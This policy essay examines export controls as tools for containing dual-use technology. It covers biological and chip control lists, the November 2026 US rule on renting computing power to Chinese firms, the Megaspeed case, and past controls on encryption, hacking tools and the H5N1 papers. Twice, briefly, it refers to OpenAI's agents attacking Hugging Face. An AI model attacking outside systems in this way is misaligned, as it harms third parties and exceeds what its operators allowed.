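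Most of these entries are based on a named organism. A newly discovered virus that could start a pandemic, the kind that worries Esvelt most, would be on the list only if it belonged to a listed group or carried a listed gene. Otherwise, governments would have to rely on catch-all rules until the list was next updated.

The equipment list covers DNA synthesisers, the machines that make DNA from a given sequence. The old threshold of 1,500 bases left out machines that could make a typical bacterial gene, about 1,000 bases long, in one piece. The new threshold includes them. Members also control software for listed synthesisers if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. More recently, they added machines that make peptides, which are short chains of the units that make up proteins. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Chemicals and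 Biological Agents Updated* notes that American law began covering these machines in December 2024.

Controls also cover know-how. E-mailing technical data counts as an export, as does giving instructions to a foreign customer by telephone. But the Australia Group exempts basic scientific research and anything in the public domain, including software that anyone can buy or download without restriction. A researcher may therefore need a licence to e-mail unpublished production data to a colleague abroad, but not once the data are freely available to everyone.

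Brockmann judges that this group has agreed on changes to its lists more consistently than the other supplier groups. Part of the reason is surely that it is the only one without Russia. But its members meet at most twice a year and have made no major reform in the past decade. Australia permanently provides the chair and the secretariat, so other members may leave too much of the work to it. Emerging technologies are also hard to list, because experts can't settle on a threshold while the properties it would measure are still changing.

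At its plenary in Sydney in July 2025, the Australia Group agreed to update its control lists and add new items (Australia Group (2025)). It updated the lists again at its most recent plenary, in Paris in June 2026. Members discussed AI at both meetings and noted "both its benefits and risks", but neither chair's statement announced a control on it. The group's influence is spreading slightly beyond its membership. In 2025, Albania and Montenegro pledged to follow its rules without joining, the first countries to do so formally since Kazakhstan in 2015.

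### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement has the much harder aim of preventing "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and dual-use goods. It replaced CoCom, a committee of 17 Western-aligned states that had restricted exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War. CoCom's members could veto each other's sales, whereas Wassenaar's members exchange information and agree on lists but decide for themselves which exports to license.

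The Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia, succeeded CoCom, which had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the change came when governments wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high-technology markets. Adding an item to the Wassenaar lists requires consensus, so Russia can keep technology off the lists even when other members don't want Russia to have it.

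Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has repeatedly blocked new controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members still agree on routine changes. At the plenary in Vienna in December 2025, they revised the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had any military significance (Wassenaar Arrangement). But several proposals on emerging technologies have failed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states and the EU responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. Britain, for example, publishes a national dual-use list alongside the common one (UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025)).

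The Commission may add items to Annex I, the EU's control list, only if member states have committed to control them under an international regime or treaty. Because Russia was blocking multilateral agreements, the member states accepted the commitments without it. They confirmed this in May 2025, and on 8 September the Commission added quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits to the list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The new entries have codes in a separate 500 series. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* describes this as the Commission's first move without international consensus since the invasion of Ukraine. The member states accepted a second set of commitments in April 2026, which the Commission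 used for that year's update.

A few of the 2026 changes show how differently the two routes now work.

| Item on the EU list | Before 20 November 2026 | After | Who agreed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated DNA and RNA synthesisers | Chains over 1,500 bases | Chains over 500 bases | Australia Group |
| Single-mode industrial lasers (general threshold) | Over 1 kilowatt | Over 2 kilowatts | Wassenaar |
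| Underwater vision and lighting systems | Listed | Removed | Wassenaar |
| Data-centre chips, by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak computing power | 6,000 or more | Also 1,600 to 6,000, if dense enough | EU member states |

With Russia as a member, Wassenaar could agree to relax old controls, but the important new ones were adopted outside it. Russia blocked an item from Wassenaar's list, but the EU still included it in its own list, Annex I. The EU's sanctions refer to Annex I, so every addition automatically falls under the ban on dual-use sales to Russia.

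Matching national controls are a reasonable substitute if the governments that adopt them host all the important suppliers. This is roughly true of the most advanced chipmaking equipment. It would not be true of a product that companies in non-participating countries also make, since buyers could turn to those companies. Controls that a smaller circle adopts are also easier to portray as a rich countries' cartel. Brockmann notes that China has sponsored three UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful uses of technology, through which developing states criticise the supplier groups. Even so, SIPRI's researchers saw no serious effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing groups. Wassenaar's members were due to meet again in December 2026, the arrangement's 30th anniversary.

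### Four approaches to dual-use technology

Supplier clubs are only one way to manage a dual-use technology. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023), a University of Maryland study of American policy since the Second World War, identifies four approaches. The choice among them, and how well each worked, depended on the security and economic situation, the nature of the technology, how far it had already spread, and what the governments and companies involved wanted.

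| Approach | Main example | Conditions at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral access denial: one country keeps the technology from all others | American nuclear secrecy from 1946 | A US monopoly, and growing distrust of Moscow | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952 |
| Allies versus adversaries: a bloc shares within and withholds from rivals | Cold War controls on advanced non-nuclear technology | American dominance, which declined as allies caught up | Limited success and frequent disputes |
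| Suppliers against seekers: producers, even rival ones, withhold from those who lack it | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Few suppliers, alarmed by India's 1974 test | Delay, resentment and some home-grown programmes |
| Cooperative management: all sides accept rules on use, with checks | Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA inspections | Denial had failed, and many states wanted reactors | Nearly universal membership and high, imperfect compliance |

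The first row is the most instructive for anyone hoping to keep a lead in AI through secrecy. In 1946 Congress classified all information on making nuclear weapons, cutting off even Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the first bomb. American leaders wrongly believed that they could corner the world's uranium and that Soviet scientists were too backward to build a bomb soon. They also underestimated how much the British wanted a bomb of their own. By 1953 President Eisenhower was offering to share civilian nuclear technology, and from 1954 American law allowed this if the recipient accepted conditions on its use.

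Gallagher and colleagues conclude that denial has slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and that cooperative management has been weaker on paper but more durable. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because cooperation had its best results with nuclear technology, which is unusually hard to make and easy to inspect. Denial also helped, since suppliers kept refusing to sell the most sensitive equipment. The history therefore doesn't show that cooperation would work better than denial for software, though it does support treating denial as a way to gain time.

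The Maryland researchers also examined five emerging technologies. They found denial both feasible and desirable only for hypersonic weapons and vehicles, and only if the purpose was to keep them from additional countries, since China and Russia already had them. Controls on computer vision, a branch of AI, looked desirable to some but infeasible, because the technology was widespread and mostly software. The researchers thought the most powerful governments and companies would regard controls on AI in general as neither feasible nor desirable. Many governments have become keener on controls since that assessment in June 2023, but software is no harder to copy now than it was then.

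They warn that a government can use controls to stay ahead of a rival or to keep a technology from dangerous users everywhere, but that the second aim may need the rival's cooperation. They think pursuing both aims at once by denying access would be counterproductive. This warning applies directly to current policy, and Amodei's appeal for Chinese cooperation faces the same conflict.

### What a control list assumes

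List-based control works well when officials can identify the item, few suppliers make it, it has to cross a border, and the danger comes from the recipient. The fermenter meets these conditions fairly well, except that many companies make fermenters. The main items covered by containment plans meet them less well.

| Assumption | AI chip | DNA sequence | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can identify the item | Yes, from its specifications | Usually, if it comes from a listed organism | Poorly, since file size is a weak guide to ability |
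| Few suppliers have it | Yes, for the best chips | No, public databases hold many | Only until someone publishes the weights |
| It crosses a border | Yes, but foreigners can also rent its use | As text it can cross unseen, and home orders don't cross at all | Perhaps never, if users abroad only send it questions |
| The danger lies with the recipient | Partly, depending on the number of chips and the purpose | Yes, but the recipient may be at home | Not always, since it may lie with the developer or the model |

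Governments have turned to chips first because chips pass most of the tests. The main difficulty is that the danger comes from thousands of chips working together, while a licence covers a particular sale.

The main weakness of export controls on DNA is that they apply only to exports. If a person orders a dangerous gene or buys a DNA synthesiser from a supplier in her own country, no licensing officer sees the order. Somebody has to check every order, regardless of who places it or where they live.

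AI models fit this system of lists and licences least well. Officials could set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, but later training can make the same model much more capable, and smaller models keep catching up with older large ones. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so controls can apply even when nothing crosses the border. But this doesn't help once a model's weights are public, because the usual exemption for freely available software would then apply.

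The last row of the table shows the basic difference: export control restrains recipients, while most containment plans also restrain makers. They do this through licences for advanced systems, bans on certain experiments or limits on the pace of development. These rules would apply even if nothing left the country. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, there was no foreign buyer or shipment for a licensing officer to refuse.

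## Controls on AI chips and rented computing power

Controls on AI chips have gone further in law than any other measure in containment plans. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022. Since 19 November 2026, it has also required licences when data centres abroad rent large amounts of those chips' computing power to Chinese companies, so American export law can apply even when no chips are shipped.

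### Why chips are a choke point

Only a few companies can do each step in making an advanced AI chip. A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs the circuits, and a manufacturer prints them onto silicon. Cherney and Lee (2025), in *Nvidia sinaliza planos para manter liderança em IA*, report that TSMC in Taiwan makes a large part of Nvidia's chips. They add that hundreds of other Taiwanese companies supply components and know-how, so a country that wanted to replace Nvidia would have to replace much of that network too.

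Manufacturers of the newest chips need machines that only a few companies build, mainly in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. If those three countries' governments act together, they can keep almost anyone from making them. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to more chipmaking equipment, apparently to match recent Dutch and Japanese restrictions (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023).

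Many AI chips never enter the United States on their way to a customer, so a law that covered only exports from the US would not apply to them. The foreign direct product rule addresses this by extending US licensing to goods that companies make abroad with certain American technology or software. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a buyer in Malaysia can therefore need a US licence.

### Measuring computing power

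The American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate (in trillions per second) × bit length

Training a model is mostly multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each result to a running total. Engineers count each step as two operations, which explains the 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number.

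Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. It runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, but the bit length doubles, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from getting a higher rating just because its maker quotes the speed for shorter, less precise numbers.

Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of a group of chips. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000, which would take 758 chips with a TPP of 15,832 each.

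| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is a small data centre by the industry's standards. At an assumed 40 per cent of peak speed, it would need nearly 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training exceeds that amount. The chip threshold therefore covers clusters far too small to train a leading model quickly, but large enough to train lesser models or run a busy commercial service.

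TPP doesn't include memory or the connections between chips, which both affect how fast a large model trains. It also measures capacity, not how long a customer uses it. For example, 700 H100s running for a year do more computing than 7,000 running for a month.

### From the first chip rule to the H200

The first rule came out on 7 October 2022. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* explains that it covered advanced chips, supercomputers in China and supplies for certain Chinese chip factories, and barred Americans from supporting some of those factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance.

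At first a chip needed a licence only if it combined high performance with a fast connection to other chips, so a designer could slow the connection and keep selling equally powerful chips. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection test to close this gap. It kept the performance threshold and added one for performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) says the density threshold is meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to equal a restricted one.

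Under the 2023 rule, a subsidiary anywhere in the world also needed a licence if its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials would normally refuse those applications. The rule also added licence requirements for many other countries, but officials would normally approve applications for them.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with an exemption for 18 close partners. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap. Small orders were exempt up to 26,900,000 TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule also covered the weights of the most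 advanced closed models, but the government has since deleted that control.

The AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any other American chip rule to containing the technology itself, because it would have limited how much computing power most of the world could accumulate, whoever was buying. It angered many buyers, and after protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

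US policy towards China changed direction several times. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with earlier limits. In April 2025 the US restricted the H20 as well, with no grace period, and Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion of inventory because it had no other buyers (Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025)). In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, won President Trump's approval to sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, according to the Associated Press.

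The same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The Federal Register (2026) gives the conditions, among them:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the shipments to customers in the United States.
- The recipient must screen its own customers, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
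- An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The first condition allows one chip to go to China for every two that American customers receive. If Nvidia shipped 300,000 chips of one model to American customers, it could ask to send 150,000 to China, almost 200 times the threshold in the November rule.

### The data-centre rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently still rent them. The National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. Some of the chips probably also reached China illegally.

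The government responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50). As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier texts used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term. An "SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip, and even an online shop's recommendation software is an "SI tool". The term does not refer to the systems far beyond human ability that Suleyman and ControlAI discuss.

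The central measure is an end-use control, which depends on how the chips will be used, not where they go. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to any data centre outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP). These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

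Suppose an operator in Japan owns 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to two Chinese companies. Their combined access is about 11.1 million TPP, so neither the operator nor its supplier needs a licence under this control. If the operator then rents them another 100 chips, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the operator needs an American licence. It bought the chips lawfully and all of them stay in the same building, but the bureau treats the new use as a transfer within the country.

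An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work between sites that operate as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule counts "linked data centers" together, even if their only links are digital. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the control also extends to a customer from another country that acts as a middleman by training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one.

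"Knowledge" of a forbidden use includes being aware that it is highly probable. Suppliers must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't provide enough, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use until the supplier resolves the doubt. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must warn recipients that a later change of use may require a licence.

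This makes it harder to stay ignorant than it was under the older catch-all rules. It also gives chip sellers a lot to investigate, which many will find difficult, especially when a customer rents through several intermediaries.

A separate requirement covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion there. It can add more countries. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports. These name the parties and give the type, number and TPP of the chips, according to the National Law Review (2026). (Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as a newly licensed destination, but it already needed licences under the 2023 rule.)

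The main practical cases look like this.

| Case | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Selling H200s to a company in China | Yes, under the January 2026 conditions |
| Selling H100s to a Japanese data centre with no customers from the embargoed countries | No |
| Renting 800 of those chips to a Chinese company to train a model | Yes |
| Renting them to it only for recommending products or content | No, but the exporter must report it |
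| Selling H100s to a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes |
| Selling H100s to an American company's data centre in Malaysia | No, with monthly reports, unless it will rent too much to Chinese companies |
| Renting chips inside the United States to a Chinese company | Not under this rule |

Data centres that already rented more than the threshold to these companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

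The recommendation exemption covers systems that only rank, filter or suggest items, and excludes any that generate new content. It spares ordinary online shops, but it could also let a large Chinese internet company move its recommendation work to rented chips abroad, freeing its chips at home to train models.

Another part of the rule is aimed at Chinese designers who have chips made at foreign factories. It gives manufacturers fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls, and sometimes requires US approval of the designer. Holland & Knight points out that this also immediately affects designers in Israel, a friendly country, because they can't qualify for one of the two approved categories.

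### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control goods, software and technology. It is less clear whether the act also covers someone who uses a chip on a customer's behalf. The Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, which Congress has not passed. Opponents can reasonably ask why the bureau supported the bill if it already had the authority.

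The bureau's legal case is strongest when a supplier sells new chips. It is then regulating a physical item at export and setting conditions on its use, as it has done with other goods for decades. Its case is weaker against an operator who bought chips lawfully years ago and is only taking on a new customer. Calling that a "transfer" stretches the word, since the company still has the chips. WilmerHale adds that the bureau does not clearly identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

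The 2023 rule already required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. The bureau now says this requirement always covered cases in which a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier data centres contestable. If the bureau is right, some operators broke the law while following what looked like official advice.

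Government officials also appear to disagree about the rule. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as evidence of a split over whether to issue it.

### Megaspeed and the enforcement record

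The rule appeared during a case that showed how hard it is to track chips after they are sold. In 2024 the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, on suspicion of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023 and more than $294 million in 2024. By then it had assets of almost $3 billion, according to the Associated Press.

In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list (Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*). American officials and Singaporean police also inspected Megaspeed that month (CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026)). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but by mid-November 2026 the authorities had not disclosed any charges.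 Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of illegal exports to China. It has since hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)).

Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, who is not related to him. American authorities reportedly suspect her of working for the Chinese government, but nobody has established this and China denies it. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its secrets or national security. The bureau released its rule three days after the resignation. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

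Megaspeed would plainly have broken the law if it smuggled the chips into China without a licence. But if it only rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere, a prosecution might depend on the bureau's new, disputed reading of the 2023 rule.

The investigation has also been slow. About two years after it began, the public still doesn't know whether any chips were diverted. A conviction may deter other companies, but it can't undo any training already done with the chips.

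Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* reports that, under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, each billion dollars would buy about 33,000 chips, or 44 times the number of H100s that triggers the new data-centre control. Smuggling on that scale could supply a serious AI developer. The charges are still allegations, however, and the share of smuggling that prosecutors detect is unknown.

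The new rule may face an early test in Malaysia. Outlook India, citing the New York Times, reported that a data centre called A201 will open there in 2027 with Nvidia servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars and supply computing power to a large Chinese technology company. The project would far exceed the threshold, so unless the exemption for recommendations applies, American officials will have to decide whether to license it.

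### Have the controls reduced China's computing power?

Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent since the start of the Biden administration. He had a strong interest in the question because he wanted to sell to China's AI market, which he expected to be worth $50 billion in 2026.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show whether China has more or less computing power than it would have had without the controls. Suppose that Chinese buyers once took 95 Nvidia chips and 5 local ones. A fall in Nvidia's share to 50 per cent could mean that they now get 5 of each, a severe shortage, or 95 of each, nearly twice as many chips as before. To tell which, one would need to know how many chips Chinese factories make and how good they are, as well as how many chips are smuggled or rented, which sales figures leave out.

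Chinese developers' results are indirect evidence of how well the controls work. Models such as GLM-5.2 trail the best closed models by months, so four years of controls have evidently not kept Chinese developers far behind. They might have been closer, or even ahead, without the controls, and more efficient training can make up for some missing chips. Chip rentals and policy reversals also mean that nobody has tested consistent controls.

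### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Huang mainly argued that the controls had backfired. In Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, he says that they gave talented Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development". This is plausible, because a Chinese developer who can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to accept a weaker local product. If she can't, a local chipmaker gets her business and feedback, and software engineers start writing programs for its chips. These improvements attract more customers, and those Nvidia has lost may not return if the US later relaxes the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025) reports that Huang also thought the restrictions had failed to prevent China from developing competing technology.

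The main reply is that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) points out that China has sought an independent one for decades, so the controls can't have created the ambition. They may have strengthened it, but they also make it harder to achieve, because Chinese factories need foreign equipment that the same rules restrict. Huang himself said that companies without access to Nvidia's chips would use the "second best" option, which puts them at a disadvantage for as long as Nvidia's chips are better.

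The reply seems stronger for the equipment controls than for those on finished chips, because withholding machines slows Chinese chipmakers directly, while withholding chips gives them customers. A government that wanted to slow domestic substitutes would therefore prioritize the equipment controls and apply them steadily. American policy on finished chips has been inconsistent. Chinese companies learned from the H20 ban that they couldn't rely on American suppliers, but the H200 approval then gave them access to powerful chips while they built up their own industry, which encourages substitutes without imposing the full shortage.

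### Slowing a rival or slowing a technology

American officials want the controls to slow a rival and to limit dangers from the technology itself. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The bureau also cites risks such as faster development of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure (Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). The two aims overlap when officials fear use by the Chinese army, but they call for different rules.

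The November rule is a real improvement on what came before as a way to slow China. It covers a large and apparently lawful source of computing power, has a low threshold and makes it hard to plead ignorance. But Chinese companies can still rent chips in the United States, and the January policy lets them apply to buy H200s. American authorities can at least find chips rented in the United States and cut off a customer. The H200 policy is harder to reconcile with the aim of slowing China, because a chip in Shanghai is at least as useful to a Chinese developer as one in Malaysia. Both rules provide for case-by-case review, so their effect will depend on how many licences officials grant.

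The rule does much less to contain AI. It places no limit on American companies, which build the most capable models and whose agents attacked Hugging Face. It also does little to stop small groups from misusing models that are already public. A single server with eight H100s can run many open-weight models, and its TPP of about 127,000 is roughly 1 per cent of the threshold.

The best argument that slowing China also contains AI is that Chinese companies make several of the strongest open-weight models, so a chip shortage that delayed those models would give everyone more time to prepare defences. A longer lead might also make a company such as Anthropic more willing to pause, since its promise to delay a dangerous model now depends on its lead. But a chip shortage in China doesn't slow OpenAI and Google, which are among Anthropic's closest competitors.

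The drawback is the conflict that Gallagher and colleagues warned about, since containing a technology everywhere may need the rival's cooperation. Moroses (2026) reports in *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* that the Chinese government said the rule went against the consensus between the two countries' leaders. This drawback may be worth accepting if the delay is long and someone uses it, but neither is assured.

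The rule could still help with containment, because operators around the world now have reason to record who rents large amounts of computing power and who owns those customers. A government that wanted to contain AI itself could use the same records to find large training runs, then ask each developer, whatever its nationality, what it was building and how it had tested it. The November rule depends on the owner's nationality and, apart from the exemption for recommendations, hardly at all on what the computing power is used for.

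## Controlling model weights, code and published research

Model weights, program code and laboratory methods can leave a country without being shipped or passing through customs, and the sender keeps the original. Export lawyers call this an intangible transfer, meaning the export of software or know-how by download, e-mail, teaching or publication.

A licence can still work when a company sends a file to one known customer, but not after publication. Once strangers have downloaded a file, nobody can find and delete every copy, so a mistaken decision to publish is permanent. Delaying publication by mistake also does some harm, but the author can still publish later.

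Most export regimes, including the Australia Group, don't try to control publication. They exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, which they define as work that mainly seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. American rules have a similar exemption for research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Licensing information that a foreign army can read in a library would achieve little, and scientists could hardly work if every conversation with a colleague abroad needed a permit.

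A researcher may need a licence to e-mail unpublished data abroad but not to post the same data publicly, so the law makes careful sharing harder than full disclosure.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States tried for decades to control encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the 1950s the government classed encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. By the 1990s banks and online shops needed encryption too, but the department readily approved only weak products, usually with 40-bit keys.

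A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations. Two years later Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so the 128-bit keys in the American version had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values as 40-bit keys.

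Foreigners could get strong encryption despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. PGP's supporters later exported its code in books and scanned the pages in Europe.

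Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He wanted to publish a paper and the source code for an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him to register as an arms dealer and apply for a licence. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it.

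Late that year, President Clinton moved export controls on commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. His order justified the controls by what encryption software does, regardless of any ideas its code might express, and the department refused to apply its usual exemption for published software. The exemption is therefore a policy choice, and a government that wanted to require licenses for open-weight models could try to remove it for them too.

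An appeals panel agreed with Bernstein in 1999, but the full court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case. The government relaxed the export rules before the court could do so. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption after a single technical review, and anyone could post encryption source code online after notifying the government. In April 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, but it didn't decide whether the export rules were lawful. The Supreme Court never considered the question. Pressure from American software companies, which were losing sales to foreign competitors, probably did at least as much to loosen the controls as Bernstein's case, which people often credit with ending them.

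The controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of a decade, which intelligence agencies presumably found useful. They also left a security weakness that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites and browsers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could force a connection to use one.

### Hacking tools and the people who report flaws

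Wassenaar's members tried to control another kind of software in December 2013. Companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold governments programs that take over phones and computers, and some governments used them against journalists and dissidents. The new entry defined "intrusion software", roughly, as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections in order to extract data, change it or run someone else's instructions. Exporters needed a licence for products that generate, deliver or control intrusion software, and for the technology to develop it, but not for the intrusion software itself.

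The control on technology for developing intrusion software also covered people it wasn't aimed at. A security researcher who finds a flaw often writes a program that exploits it, to prove that the flaw is real, and sends the program to the software's maker, who may be in another country. On a plain reading, she is exporting controlled technology. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the control in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and didn't adopt the rule. HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that autumn because of the legal difficulties.

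American diplomats then asked the other members to amend the entry. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The first version of the control described a technique that both attackers and defenders use. The amendment added the purpose of the exchange and the recipient's role, which distinguish attackers from defenders much better. But neither version could help against theft. In July 2015 intruders broke into Hacking Team and published its source code, and criminals were using some of its methods within days.

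### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those with a confirmed infection. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in influenza research.

In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the detailed methods and mutations, though it could only recommend this. Officials wanted to give the full papers to scientists with a good reason to see them, but found no workable way to do so. After Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, the board changed its mind in March 2012, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had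 appeared in full by the end of June.

The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to the American journal, because the manuscript contained technology relating to a virus on the EU's control list. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. Erasmus then went to court, arguing that the exemptions for basic research and public information covered the work.

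A district court sided with the government in September 2013, holding that the research had a practical aim and that the paper contained methods that weren't yet public. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside without settling the main question, since Fouchier had applied for and received a licence.

It is therefore unclear whether a European virologist needs a licence to publish. If the district court was right, the exemption for basic research covers much less virology than scientists assume, because most funders want the research to have some practical benefit. The opposite reading would let any scientist avoid export controls by submitting a paper.

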